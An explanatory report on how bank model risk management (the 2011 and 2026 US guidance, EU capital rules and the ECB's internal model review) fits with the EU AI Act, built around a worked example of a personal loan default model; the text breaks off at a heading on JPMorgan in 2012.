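# How bank model risk rules and other sector regimes should fit with general AI laws

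## One credit model under two sets of rules

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to, what interest to charge and how much money to set aside for losses. Model risk management is the process a bank uses to list, test, approve, monitor and retire those models. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on it in 2011. They replaced that guidance in April 2026, together with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks.

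A newer kind of law covers AI systems in every industry. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the first comprehensive one. It covers some models that banks already have to justify to their supervisors, most clearly those that score individuals for credit. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether a bank should comply with both sets of rules separately, use compliance with one to satisfy the other, or be subject to only one.

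### The example bank and its loan model

Suppose a bank with more than $30 billion in assets lends to individuals in both the European Union and the United States. Its own staff build a machine-learning model for personal loans. The model uses each applicant's income, existing debts, length of employment and repayment history to estimate the probability that the applicant will default within a year. The bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above 5% and uses the estimate to set everyone else's interest rate. A training algorithm fitted the formula that links the inputs to the estimate using records of past loans, and nobody at the bank wrote it by hand.

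The most familiar failure is that the bank loses money. Suppose it makes 10,000 loans of €10,000 each, the model estimates an average default probability of 2%, and the bank loses 60% of what defaulters owe. It then expects to lose €1.2 million. If the true default rate is 4%, it loses €2.4 million, and the interest rates it charged are too low to cover the difference.

Other errors harm applicants. Suppose the training records contain few recent immigrants, and the model estimates their default probability at 8% when it is really 3%. The bank refuses them all and loses some interest income, which may never stand out in its accounts, while the applicants go without a loan or pay more for one elsewhere. The bank may not notice the error, because the applicants it refused have no repayment record with it and are left out of the usual comparison of predictions with outcomes.

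A third possibility is trouble for the financial system. If many lenders bought scores from one vendor, or trained their models on the same records, a single error could hit all of them in the same year and they might cut back lending together. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a similar problem inside one bank, called aggregate risk, which arises when several models share assumptions, data or methods and can fail at the same time. Applying this idea to the whole financial system is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

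### Models, sector regimes and general AI laws

The American guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. This definition covers the example bank's loan model, but not a sum in a spreadsheet or a fixed rule such as refusing every applicant under 18. The guidance also excludes generative AI, but this does not affect the loan model, which only produces a number.

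The same guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences from a model, including from decisions that people base on its output. Even an accurate model can carry high model risk if the bank uses it for something it was not built for. The underpriced loans clearly fit this definition. The wrongful refusals of immigrants fit less easily, because the immigrants bear most of the harm. That harm counts only to the extent that it also costs the bank money, such as through lost business or legal costs.

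A sector regime is the set of rules and supervision that applies to one industry, such as banking or insurance, whatever technology a firm uses. A general AI law applies to AI systems across industries, so specialists call it horizontal. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *AI regulation in financial services*, prudential rules, the part of banking law meant to keep banks solvent, aim at financial stability, while the AI Act centres on fundamental rights. This is roughly right, but bank supervisors also enforce consumer protection law, so a sector regime as a whole may protect applicants even where its model risk guidance does not.

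### Guidance, binding law and examination

Much of the American model risk regime is guidance, which tells banks how an agency sees a subject and what it regards as sound practice. Unlike statutes and regulations, guidance does not create obligations that the agency can enforce. The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), a rule that binds the Federal Reserve itself, bars its examiners from criticising a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance and bars the board from bringing enforcement actions on that ground. Examiners may still cite guidance for examples of safe conduct.

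The 2026 model risk guidance takes the same position, but a footnote adds that supervisors may act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. So the example bank does not break a rule merely by skipping a step the guidance recommends, but supervisors may act against it if the omission leads to something a statute or regulation forbids.

Two public interest groups opposed the 2021 rule. One argued that examiners need to be able to criticise imprudent practices before they become violations, above all at large banks, where delay could lead to a broader crisis. A petition on behalf of the banks had asked the agencies to limit formal criticism to breaches of law and demonstrably unsafe practices. The agencies declined to go that far in 2021, reasoning that catching deficient practices early benefits both the public and the banks.

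Supervisors find out about such practices through examinations, in which agency staff review a bank's records and controls and report their conclusions to its management. Examinations recur for as long as the bank is in business. The FDIC examines small banks every 12 or 18 months and estimates that this amounts to between 1,319 and 1,978 examinations a year (Federal Register, 2026).

Examination reports and supervisory conclusions also count as non-public information under the rules that the OCC (2026) describes, so an applicant whom the loan model has refused cannot look up what examiners thought of the model. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher, in *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), the two agencies have proposed letting banks share such material with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without asking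 permission each time, but this would not give refused applicants access to it.

The OCC and FDIC redefined the types of examiner findings in a rule that took effect on 2 November 2026. The most important type is the "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank has to correct. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains that examiners may now issue one only if the bank has violated a banking or banking-related law or has departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. A departure counts only if it has caused material financial harm, could reasonably be expected to, or creates a risk of material loss to the deposit insurance fund. Lesser weaknesses become "supervisory observations", which the bank is free to ignore. The threshold for material harm is lower for banks that are larger, more complex or otherwise riskier.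 The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

Suppose examiners find that nobody independent ever tested the example bank's loan model. They can require the bank to fix this if its personal loan book is large enough for an undetected error to do material harm, but otherwise they can only make an observation. If they find that the model turns away creditworthy immigrants, they need a violation of a banking-related law or a material financial effect on the bank before they can issue a matter requiring attention.

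Some commenters on the proposal objected that weak policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble. The agencies replied in the Federal Register that this did not match their supervisory experience. Other commenters complained that the rule ignored risks to the financial system as a whole. The agencies answered that such risks are not the focus of these particular powers, but that closer attention to the largest risks at each bank should strengthen the system too. The first objection has some force for models, because testing and documentation are procedures, and a bank that skips them usually does so well before any loss appears.

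### The AI Act and the bank's place in it

The AI Act's duties rise with risk. It bans a few practices, requires disclosure for systems such as chatbots, and leaves most other systems alone. High-risk systems, the tier below the banned practices, must meet requirements on risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight, and go through a conformity assessment to check that they do. The European Union's *Annex III*, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud. A listed system can avoid the high-risk label if, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur explains in *High-risk AI systems*, and profiling includes the automated evaluation of a person's economic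 situation, which is what the loan model does. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the start of the duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Under the amended Act, the high-risk duties apply to a system already in use before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. A bank that launched its loan model in early 2027 and left the design alone would not have to meet them. But sound model risk management often leads a bank to rebuild a model whose performance has slipped. A rebuild could well trigger the duties, so a bank that maintains its models may come under them sooner than one that doesn't.

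The bank's duties also depend on its role. Under the Act, a provider develops a system and markets it or puts it into service, and a deployer uses it. The example bank built its own model and uses it, so it has the duties of both. If it had bought the model, it would normally be only a deployer, with duties to oversee and monitor the system, keep logs, report incidents and assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. Hogan Lovells warns that this can change, because a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and banks frequently tune purchased models on their own data.

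The Omnibus softens the effect of such a switch. The original provider has to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Bank validators would welcome the same help, since the American guidance acknowledges that vendors may withhold the code, data or methods behind their products.

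### Five ways the two regimes can relate

When a sector regime and a general AI law both apply to the loan model, lawmakers have five basic options. They can choose different options for different duties. The EU AI Act uses all five, though not all of them for banks.

1. Both regimes apply in full. The bank meets each set of duties separately and keeps evidence for each. This is what happens when a law is silent about overlap. Hogan Lovells gives human oversight and data governance as examples: the Act has no bridging rule for them, even where financial law already contains extensive requirements.

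2. One regime counts as compliance with the other. This is deemed compliance: a firm that meets a duty under one law is treated as having met the matching duty under the second. The Omnibus does it for cybersecurity. A high-risk system that satisfies certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's own cybersecurity requirements.

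3. The procedures merge. Under an integration clause the duty stays in force, but the firm may meet it inside a procedure it already has. A bank that has to assess a model's effect on fundamental rights has often written a data protection impact assessment for the same model. It may now refer to that document or copy parts of it across, and it has to write afresh only what the older assessment does not cover.

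4. The sector is exempt. An equivalence exemption frees a firm from a law, or from part of it, if its sector regime is at least as strict. The Omnibus contains a narrow version for AI in certain regulated products. The European Commission may limit particular duties where product law gives equal or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. Credit scoring is outside this provision. Any such exemption turns on who judges equivalence, and whether they compare the text of the rules or the protection that people actually get.

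5. The sector regime absorbs the general requirements. Here the general law steps back and regulators write its substance into the sector's own rules. The EU did this for machinery in 2026. As the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) summarises the change, AI in machinery is now outside the direct scope of the high-risk rules, and the Commission can add AI-specific health and safety requirements under machinery law instead. Under an exemption the sector's rules stay as they were, whereas absorption adds to them.

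These options settle what the example bank has to do, but who checks that it has done so is a separate choice. The Act relies on national market surveillance authorities, which for financial firms are mostly the existing financial supervisors. A bank supervisor in that role can already see the loan model's validation file. If confidentiality rules resembled the American ones, a separate AI authority might need the bank supervisor's consent to read the supervisor's examination findings.

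## How banks validate and challenge their models

The work recorded in a bank's validation file starts before anyone writes code and continues until the bank stops using the model. The fullest official account of that work is still the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. SR 26-2, which replaced it in April 2026, keeps most of its structure but is 12 pages long instead of 21. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), an examiners' handbook that the agency withdrew along with the 2011 guidance, adds detail on who in a bank does what.

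Three groups of staff, which bankers call the three lines of defence, share the work. The business unit that uses a model owns it and is responsible for its performance. At the example bank, the personal lending division owns the loan model. Independent risk management, a department outside the business units, includes the validators and can restrict a model's use. Internal audit checks whether the other two groups do their jobs, without repeating the validation.

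### Purpose, inventory and ranking

The lending division starts by stating the model's purpose in writing, and later tests measure the model against this statement. A loan model's purpose might be to estimate the probability that an applicant for an unsecured loan of up to €20,000 will default within a year, so that the bank can accept or refuse applicants and set interest rates. Problems usually arise years later, when somebody finds a new use for the model. If the bank's small-business team used it to score shop owners, the estimates could be badly wrong, because shop owners' incomes vary more than salaries do. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance treats further analysis of the new use as sound practice in such cases.

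A designated employee then enters the model in the inventory, the bank's register of models in development, in use or recently retired. The OCC's handbook lists more than 20 items that an entry may contain, including the model's owner, its inputs, any restrictions on its use, the dates of past and planned validations, and whether other models depend on it. If the bank feeds the loan model's estimates into the model that sets its loss reserves, an error in the loan model spreads to the reserve model, and a validator would find the connection in the inventory.

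If a model is missing from a bank's inventory, nobody schedules a validation for it. Staff who want to avoid the work can argue that their method is too simple to count as a model. A points table fitted to old loan records ten years ago can easily be mistaken for a fixed rule.

Risk staff next decide how much scrutiny the model needs. Under the 2026 guidance, this depends mainly on materiality, which combines exposure (how much of the bank's business depends on the output) with purpose (how important the model's use is). Staff also consider inherent risk, which is higher for models that are complex, rest on many assumptions or use weak data.

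The loan model is used for 10,000 loans of €10,000 each a year, a total of €100 million, which is well under 1% of the example bank's assets. But the bank also uses the model to manage its credit risk, which the agencies generally treat as making a model more important, and the machine-learning formula is complex. Most banks would probably rank it fairly high. If the example bank ranked it as immaterial, its staff could just list the model, track its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

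Exposure, like the 2026 definition of model risk, covers only what the bank has at stake. The size of the loan portfolio does not reflect the thousands of people the bank may turn down each year.

### Development and testing

Developers choose the data, inputs and method, then fit the model and test it. They also write documentation, which under the 2011 guidance should let someone unfamiliar with the model understand how it works and what its limits are.

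Suppose the developers have records of the loans that the bank made from 2020 to 2024. They fit the formula to 80% of the loans from 2020 to 2023. An out-of-sample test then uses the other 20% of those loans to check that the formula also works on loans it was not fitted to. An out-of-time test uses the loans from 2024 to check that the formula still works when conditions change. The developers also try extreme inputs, such as an applicant with no income or with an income of €1 million.

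Development can fail because it involves many judgement calls that look technical. For instance, many European borrowers had payment holidays in 2020, so loans from that year may look safer than they were. The developers have to decide whether to drop, adjust or keep that year's data, and each choice changes the estimates. The 2011 guidance warns that statistical tests often cannot settle such questions, and recommends using several tests with different strengths. It also recommends tracking any mismatch between the data and the bank's actual customers so that users know about it. The shortage of recent immigrants in the example bank's records is one such mismatch, which the developers can report only if they look for it.

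### Conceptual soundness

Validators assess whether a model performs as expected and what its limits are. The three parts of validation are a review of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Validators generally do the first two before the bank uses the model, and they write a report listing the model's limitations and the changes it needs.

To assess conceptual soundness, validators check whether a model's data suit its purpose, its assumptions are reasonable and each input is justified. This was easier when people wrote formulas by hand and could defend every term. For models where checking the theory is impractical, the 2026 guidance offers two substitutes: interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input contributed to a result, and comparison with another model. The OCC's handbook set a higher bar for decisions such as whether to grant credit, calling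 for a thorough understanding of how the model reaches its conclusions.

Sensitivity analysis gives validators some understanding of how a model behaves. They change one input slightly and watch the output. Suppose they raise an applicant's income by €50 a month and the estimated default probability rises from 4.8% to 5.3%. If the bank's cutoff lies between those figures, it would refuse the applicant for earning more, a flaw that the developers need to explain or remove.

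Banks can also build a challenger model, a second model of the same thing, and investigate wherever the two give different results. Similar results are weaker evidence than they look, because a challenger trained on the same loan records would be based on the same few immigrants and might well overestimate their risk in the same way.

Validators' most common shortcut is to review the developers' documents without running their own tests. The 2011 guidance therefore recommends additional analysis and testing where necessary.

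### Outcomes analysis and a worked backtest

Outcomes analysis compares a model's estimates with what actually happened. Its best-known form is the backtest, which uses data from a period that the developers left out. Suppose the validators run the original applications for 10,000 loans from 2025 through the new model, and the average default probability is 3.0%, or 300 expected defaults. According to the bank's records, 320 of these borrowers defaulted within a year.

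Even a perfect model would rarely get the number exactly right. If borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays by chance, is

√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 17

where *n* is the number of loans and *p* is the predicted default rate. If the model is right, the count should fall within about two standard deviations of 300, or between 267 and 333, about 95% of the time. The observed 320 is 1.2 standard deviations above 300, so the model passes.

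However, borrowers do not default independently, because a recession costs many of them their jobs at once. If every pair of borrowers has a default correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation becomes

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

A correlation of just 0.001 between borrowers' defaults raises the standard deviation of the number of defaults from 17 to about 57, and the 95% range widens to roughly 190 to 410 defaults. The wider range is more realistic, but it makes the test weaker. If the true default rate were 4%, about 400 borrowers would default and the model would still pass. If the bank lost 60% of each €10,000 loan that defaulted, the extra 100 defaults would cost it €600,000 that its interest rates did not cover. One year's backtest therefore cannot show whether extra defaults come from a flawed model or an unusually bad year. According to the 2011 guidance, backtesting may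 require a large number of forecasts, made under different conditions or over several periods.

A correct total can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the model estimated a 2% chance of default for half of the 10,000 borrowers and 4% for the other half, so the validators expected 100 defaults in the first half and 200 in the second. Instead, 170 borrowers defaulted in the first half and 150 in the second. The total is still 320, but the borrowers rated safer were riskier, and the bank charged them less. Validators therefore test whether a model ranks borrowers correctly, which specialists call discriminatory power, separately from whether its estimates are accurate.

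Errors are even harder to detect in small groups. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 borrowers are recent immigrants, for whom the model again estimates 8% when the true rate is 3%. The validators would expect 8 defaults and might see 3, a difference too small to notice in a total of 320. Testing this group separately would probably not settle the matter, because even if the 8% estimate were right, chance could produce between about 3 and 13 defaults. The bank needs more evidence about these borrowers, such as credit bureau records of their loans from other lenders.

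### Approval and limits on use

A committee or a senior risk officer reads the validation report and decides whether the bank may use the model. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should either hold back a model with significant deficiencies until it fixes them or use the model only under tight constraints, and it should reject a model it cannot fix. For the loan model, the committee might set a maximum loan of €20,000 and require a loan officer to review every refusal of an applicant with less than two years of credit history in the country. The review requirement is aimed directly at the immigrants, but it works only if loan officers have the time and authority to overturn the model's decisions.

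The committee may also add a safety margin, such as one percentage point on every estimate, if it suspects that the model is too optimistic. That margin would better protect the bank against losses, but the bank would refuse every applicant whose original estimate was between 4% and 5%. The 2011 guidance warns that an adjustment that looks conservative may not be, and that banks should not use conservatism as an excuse to leave a poor model alone. This warning concerns the accuracy of the bank's risk estimates rather than the effect on applicants.

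A bank that urgently needs a model can start using it before validation is complete, as long as it tells the people who rely on the model that validation is incomplete and adds controls, such as a cap on lending. Because a temporary exception can become permanent, the OCC's handbook suggests that reports to the board include models with overdue validations and models in use without any validation.

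### Ongoing monitoring

Monitoring begins when the bank puts the model into use. The lending division usually produces regular reports, which the validators review to check that the model's input data are still correct, that applicants still resemble the people in the training records, and that the model still performs within its limits. The bank has to wait a year to learn whether a loan defaults within a year, so it also watches for earlier signs, such as the share of new borrowers who miss a payment in the first three months.

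A common measure of change among applicants is the population stability index. The bank divides applicants into bands by score and compares each band's share of applicants now with its share when the bank built the model:

index = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Both factors always have the same sign, so every change in a band's share raises the index. Suppose the three bands originally held 20%, 50% and 30% of applicants and now hold 30%, 50% and 20%. The first band contributes 0.10 × ln(1.5) ≈ 0.04, the second contributes nothing and the third contributes −0.10 × ln(0.67) ≈ 0.04. The index is about 0.08. By convention, a value below 0.10 means little change, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 means a major shift.

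These thresholds are rules of thumb. If the bank refuses the applicants in the first band, its refusal rate has risen from 20% to 30% while the index still indicates little change. Conversely, a new advertising campaign might attract many younger applicants and push the index above 0.25 while the model's estimates remain accurate for each of them. The index measures change in the applicants, so the bank needs other tests to find out whether the model is now wrong.

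Overrides also provide evidence. An override happens when a loan officer rejects the model's answer, for example by lending to someone the model scored as too risky. According to the Federal Reserve and OCC, frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, often mean the model needs revision. Overrides would also give the bank in the example repayment records for some of the immigrants it would otherwise refuse.

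Monitoring fails when nobody has to act on the results. A bank needs to decide in advance what it will do when a measure crosses its threshold and who can restrict the model in the meantime.

### Changing and retiring a model

When performance slips, the developers adjust or rebuild the model, and the validators test the new version before the bank uses it. The 2011 guidance recommends running both versions and comparing each with actual outcomes. If the new version does no better than the old one, it needs more work. But a team might make ten small changes, none of which seems important enough to require validation, and end up with a model that no validator has examined. This problem is most severe in models that update themselves as new data arrive, and the OCC's handbook suggested that banks set rules for how often to validate them.

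A model's owner is responsible for retiring it, together with risk staff. They remove it from use, record the date in the inventory and check whether any other model still depends on its estimates. If they overlook the loss-reserve model, it may keep using the last estimates it received. A bank can also lose a purchased model when the vendor goes out of business or ends support. The 2011 guidance recommended contingency plans for this, but the 2026 text does not mention them.

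### What makes a challenge effective

All of these steps depend on someone being willing and able to object, which the agencies call effective challenge. Under the 2026 guidance, the people who do this must have the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to remain objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. The 2011 text listed incentives, competence and influence, and treated independence as a way of giving validators the right incentives.

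Suppose a validator at the example bank suspects that the model overestimates immigrants' risk. A validator without expertise would stop after seeing that the backtest passed. A validator whose bonus depended on how quickly the bank launched new products would be tempted to leave the problem out of the report. A validator without standing could describe the problem clearly, but the head of lending could still launch the model.

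Standing is the easiest of these conditions to overlook because it is hard to see in a validation report. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested looking for past cases in which validation had led a bank to change a model or how it was used. If a validation team has approved every model for five years, the bank may have excellent developers, but an examiner would have good reason to ask whether the team has enough standing to get models changed.

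Expertise and independence can also conflict, because the people who built a model understand it best. The OCC's handbook notes that developers and validators often have very similar skills and tend to consult each other informally, which can weaken the separation between them. The 2011 guidance allowed developers to do some of the validation work if an independent person reviewed it critically and did further testing.

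Staff who use a model can also challenge it, but they have a stake in its decisions. Loan officers are likely to complain when the model refuses good customers, because they lose business, but less likely to complain when it approves too many people. Applicants have no place in this process, so their interests depend on whether somebody inside the bank raises them.

### From the 2011 guidance to the 2026 guidance

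In the US, the OCC issued a bulletin on credit scoring models in 1997 and another on model validation in 2000. The 2011 guidance went beyond validation to cover the whole life of a model, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued its replacement on 17 April 2026 without first asking for public comment. The table compares the 2011 and 2026 versions.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
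|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex methods, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
| Model risk | Potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on wrong or misused outputs | Potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models |
| Banks | All, in proportion to their use of models; the FDIC generally exempted those with under $1 billion in assets | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
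| Review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Board of directors | Approves policies and reviews them every year, or delegates this | No specific duties |
| Legal force | Refers to "supervisory expectations" | States that it sets no enforceable standards |

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), described the new text as more flexible and expected it to reduce the burden on banks, but advised banks to keep protections in proportion to their risks. The guidance may still apply to a bank below the $30 billion line if it relies heavily on complex models. Under the 2026 text, non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, while the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not. The practical difference is probably small,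 because all three agencies can still act on unsafe practices and violations of law.

The change in the definition of model risk matters more for applicants. The 2011 definition covered adverse consequences in general, but its examples were all harms to the bank: financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to its reputation. A model that wrongly refused immigrants could clearly damage a bank's reputation, so validators had a reason to raise the problem even if the lost profit was small. The new definition does not mention reputation. The Federal Reserve had already stopped covering reputational risk in its examinations in June 2025, according to a notice on its copy of *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that accompanied the original text.

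The agencies also withdrew material that dealt more directly with applicants. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, the OCC rescinded its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models and its 2021 handbook. The handbook had suggested that banks adopt standards to prevent models from discriminating and that internal auditors check the data for bias. The 2026 guidance has no equivalent passage, though banks still have to obey fair lending laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

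Under the 2026 guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. This is less of a change than it might seem, because the 2011 text already said that independence was not an end in itself and that supervisors should judge it by actions and outcomes. But the 2011 text also said that people with no responsibility for developing or using the model should generally do the validation, and the new guidance drops that. A small team of specialists who work close to the developers may well produce better criticism than a separate department that lacks the skills. However, an examiner can check an organisation chart quickly, while judging the rigour of a review may mean repeating part of it.

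The guidance excludes both generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The agencies' stated reason is that both are new and changing quickly. As a result, the guidance may cover only part of a lending process. If the example bank used a language model to work out from applicants' employment letters how long they had held their jobs, the guidance would cover the loan model that received this information but not the language model, for which the bank would have to rely on its general risk management.

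In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, particularly banks' use of AI. There was no sign of it by early December 2026. Meanwhile, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which cites Reuters.

The OCC then acted alone, publishing *Super Intelligence* (2026) on 4 November, a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence", after an executive order that introduced the term. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems. The OCC suggests classifying a system by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people supervise it. A simple program that can make payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts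 internal documents.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some model risk principles may be useful for super intelligence systems, but banks can adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the validation work. The framework sets no requirements for banks. It gives OCC examiners some of the guidance they lacked, while examiners at the other two federal banking agencies have only the general principle that banks should manage their risks.

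### Binding validation rules in the European Union

EU law requires banks to validate some of their models. Banks must hold capital in proportion to the risk of their loans. Capital is money from shareholders and other investors that can absorb losses. Under the Capital Requirements Regulation of 2013, a bank can ask its supervisor for permission to calculate part of its loan risk with its own models instead of standard percentages. Lower default estimates generally mean that the bank needs less capital, so it has an incentive to be optimistic. The regulation therefore sets conditions, including validation, that the bank must meet to get and keep permission.

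Article 174 covers statistical models that sort borrowers into risk grades. The models must predict well and have no material biases, and the bank must check that their input data are accurate and complete. It must also validate the models regularly, which includes monitoring their performance and stability, reviewing their design and testing their outputs against outcomes. American validators work through nearly the same three parts. People must also review the models' results and take account of relevant information that the models leave out.

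Article 185 requires the bank to compare actual default rates with its estimates for each grade and to update this analysis at least once a year. The bank must analyse why any actual rate falls outside the expected range, and raise its estimates if actual defaults stay above them. Comparing each grade would reveal the two errors that cancelled out in the earlier example. The total of 320 defaults looked acceptable, but the group with a 2% estimate had 170 defaults instead of 100, which the bank would have to explain separately.

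A bank that no longer meets the conditions must notify its supervisor and either present a plan to return to compliance or show that the effect is immaterial. The supervisor can ultimately withdraw its permission, which would usually force the bank to hold more capital.

The United States also has binding validation rules. The OCC's handbook noted in 2021 that certain banks had to meet validation requirements under the capital rules, separately from the guidance. In both places, the strictest duties apply to models that determine capital. If the example bank used its loan model only to approve and price loans, and used the standard percentages to calculate capital, Articles 174 and 185 would not apply. In practice the two uses often overlap, because the regulation also requires a bank's internal risk ratings to play an essential role in approving credit.

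Even where these articles apply, they do little for the immigrants in the example. "Material biases" here means systematically wrong estimates, not discrimination, and an overestimate for a small group hardly affects the bank's total capital. Article 174 also requires the training data to be representative of the bank's actual borrowers, who do not include people it has refused.

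## What supervisors have found about bank validation

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has published a detailed account of how well their models met the EU's rules. In the United States, most public evidence comes from banks that had large losses or failed. Economists have also used loan records to test whether banks' own models understate risk. Almost all of this evidence concerns conventional statistical models, not machine learning.

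### The ECB's review of internal models

The ECB launched its review of banks' internal models in 2016 because it suspected that banks' capital requirements differed partly because of modelling choices, not just loan risk. Supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019 (ECB, 2021). These banks held more than 85% of the assets of all banks under the ECB's direct supervision, according to the full project report, *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (ECB, 2021).

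A typical team had eight or nine people, drawn from the ECB, national supervisors and consultancy firms. They spent about 14 weeks on site, where they read the model's documentation, interviewed staff and ran a common set of tests on the bank's data. Supervisors from outside the authority leading the investigation then checked the draft report, so that similar faults received similar ratings. The bank could comment before the report became final. The whole process took about 30 weeks on average.

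The teams examined nearly every approved model for trading risks, but there were too many credit models to examine them all. The ECB chose credit models that together covered 66% of the relevant lending. It picked those that covered the most lending and those that seemed to perform badly, for example because the bank's own validators or auditors had criticized them. A typical credit model may therefore have fewer faults than the ones in the review.

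The teams reported more than 5,800 findings, or about 29 per investigation. They graded each from F1 to F4 according to its effect on the bank's finances, capital or controls, and about 30% fell into the two most severe grades. The table gives the share of investigations with at least one finding in those two grades on each subject. Loss given default is the share of a defaulted loan that the bank never recovers, which was 60% for the example bank.

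| Type of model | Investigations | Investigations with a severe finding |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to individuals and small businesses | 85 | 67% on probability of default; 95% on loss given default, where the team reviewed it |
| Loans to larger companies and to other banks | 76 | 96% on probability of default or loss given default |
| Losses on trading | 31 | About 60% on the method for estimating losses |
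| Losses when a trading partner defaults | 8 | 63% on validation |

More than 70% of the investigations into loans to individuals, the example bank's business, ended without a severe finding on how banks calculated past default rates. The more common weakness was that the models ranked borrowers poorly, so people with quite different risks received similar estimates.

Some faults were simple. The rules require a bank to calculate each year's default rate and then average the yearly rates. In an illustration by the ECB, a bank grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years while its default rate falls from 5.0% to 2.3%. The average of the seven rates is 3.1%. Several banks had instead divided all their defaults by all their borrowers, which in this illustration gives

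280 ÷ 10,300 ≈ 2.7%

The result is about 11.5% too low because the safer years have more borrowers and so get more weight. Someone has to read the calculation to find the mistake, because a backtest against the latest year would not catch it: 2.7% looks cautious next to 2.3%.

### What the ECB found about validators

The ECB also reviewed how 55 banks governed their credit models. The review relied on documents, questionnaires and short visits, so it was less detailed than the investigations. It produced 45 formal findings of non-compliance, of which 14 concerned validation, more than any other subject. Banks often lacked suitable tests or thresholds for backtesting, borrower ranking, model stability and overrides. Some had not organised their staff so that validators were independent. Few had a comprehensive framework for model risk management, and almost half had missing or incomplete principles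 for documenting models.

The ECB nevertheless judged that most of these banks met the broad requirements then in force, but that they generally fell short of upcoming stricter standards. It also believed, but could not demonstrate, that governance affected capital requirements less than the banks' modelling choices did.

Validators had the weakest results at the eight banks with models that estimate losses when a trading partner defaults. Of the 236 findings at these banks, 60 concerned validation, more than any other topic. Model developers were still mainly responsible for backtesting, and at four of the eight banks the ECB thought that validators did not challenge this work enough. Independent validation is meant to prevent this, although eight banks is a small group and these models are among the most technical that banks use.

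### What the ECB made banks change

EU supervisors can attach binding conditions to a bank's permission to use a model. The ECB issued or prepared 253 decisions after the investigations, and 74% of them contained at least one limitation, which restricts or modifies the use of a model until the bank fixes the fault. The most common type applied a multiplier to raise the bank's estimates of the probability of default. For loans to individuals and small businesses, 57% of these multipliers were between 1.1 and 1.2, but 10% were above 1.5. An estimate of 3% would usually become 3.3% to 3.6% in the capital calculation, and occasionally more than 4.5%.

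The ECB estimated that the limitations it imposed, together with the model changes it approved during the review, would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12%, or about €275 billion. Risk-weighted assets are a total in which riskier loans count for more. At the basic EU requirement of 8%, banks would need about €22 billion more capital for the increase. The median bank's ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets fell by about half a percentage point.

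The 12% figure does not measure how wrong the models were. Limitations are temporary, and many were set cautiously because the bank lacked the data to calculate the size of the error. Approved model changes can raise or lower capital for reasons unrelated to any fault. The estimate also leaves out changes banks made before the investigators arrived and the long-term effect of fixes the banks still had to make.

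The ECB noticed that it more often ordered banks to change their method where the law was specific, as with the calculation of default rates. Where the law left banks free to design their own approach, it often told them to analyse, justify or document what they had done. A bank can comply with an order to document a weak method without improving the method much, so open-ended rules may lead to more documentation rather than better models.

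The review was also expensive. Even before it began, supervisors had too few staff to handle banks' ordinary requests for model approvals, and they completed the review only by hiring consultants and moving people from other inspections.

### JPMorgan's risk model in 2012

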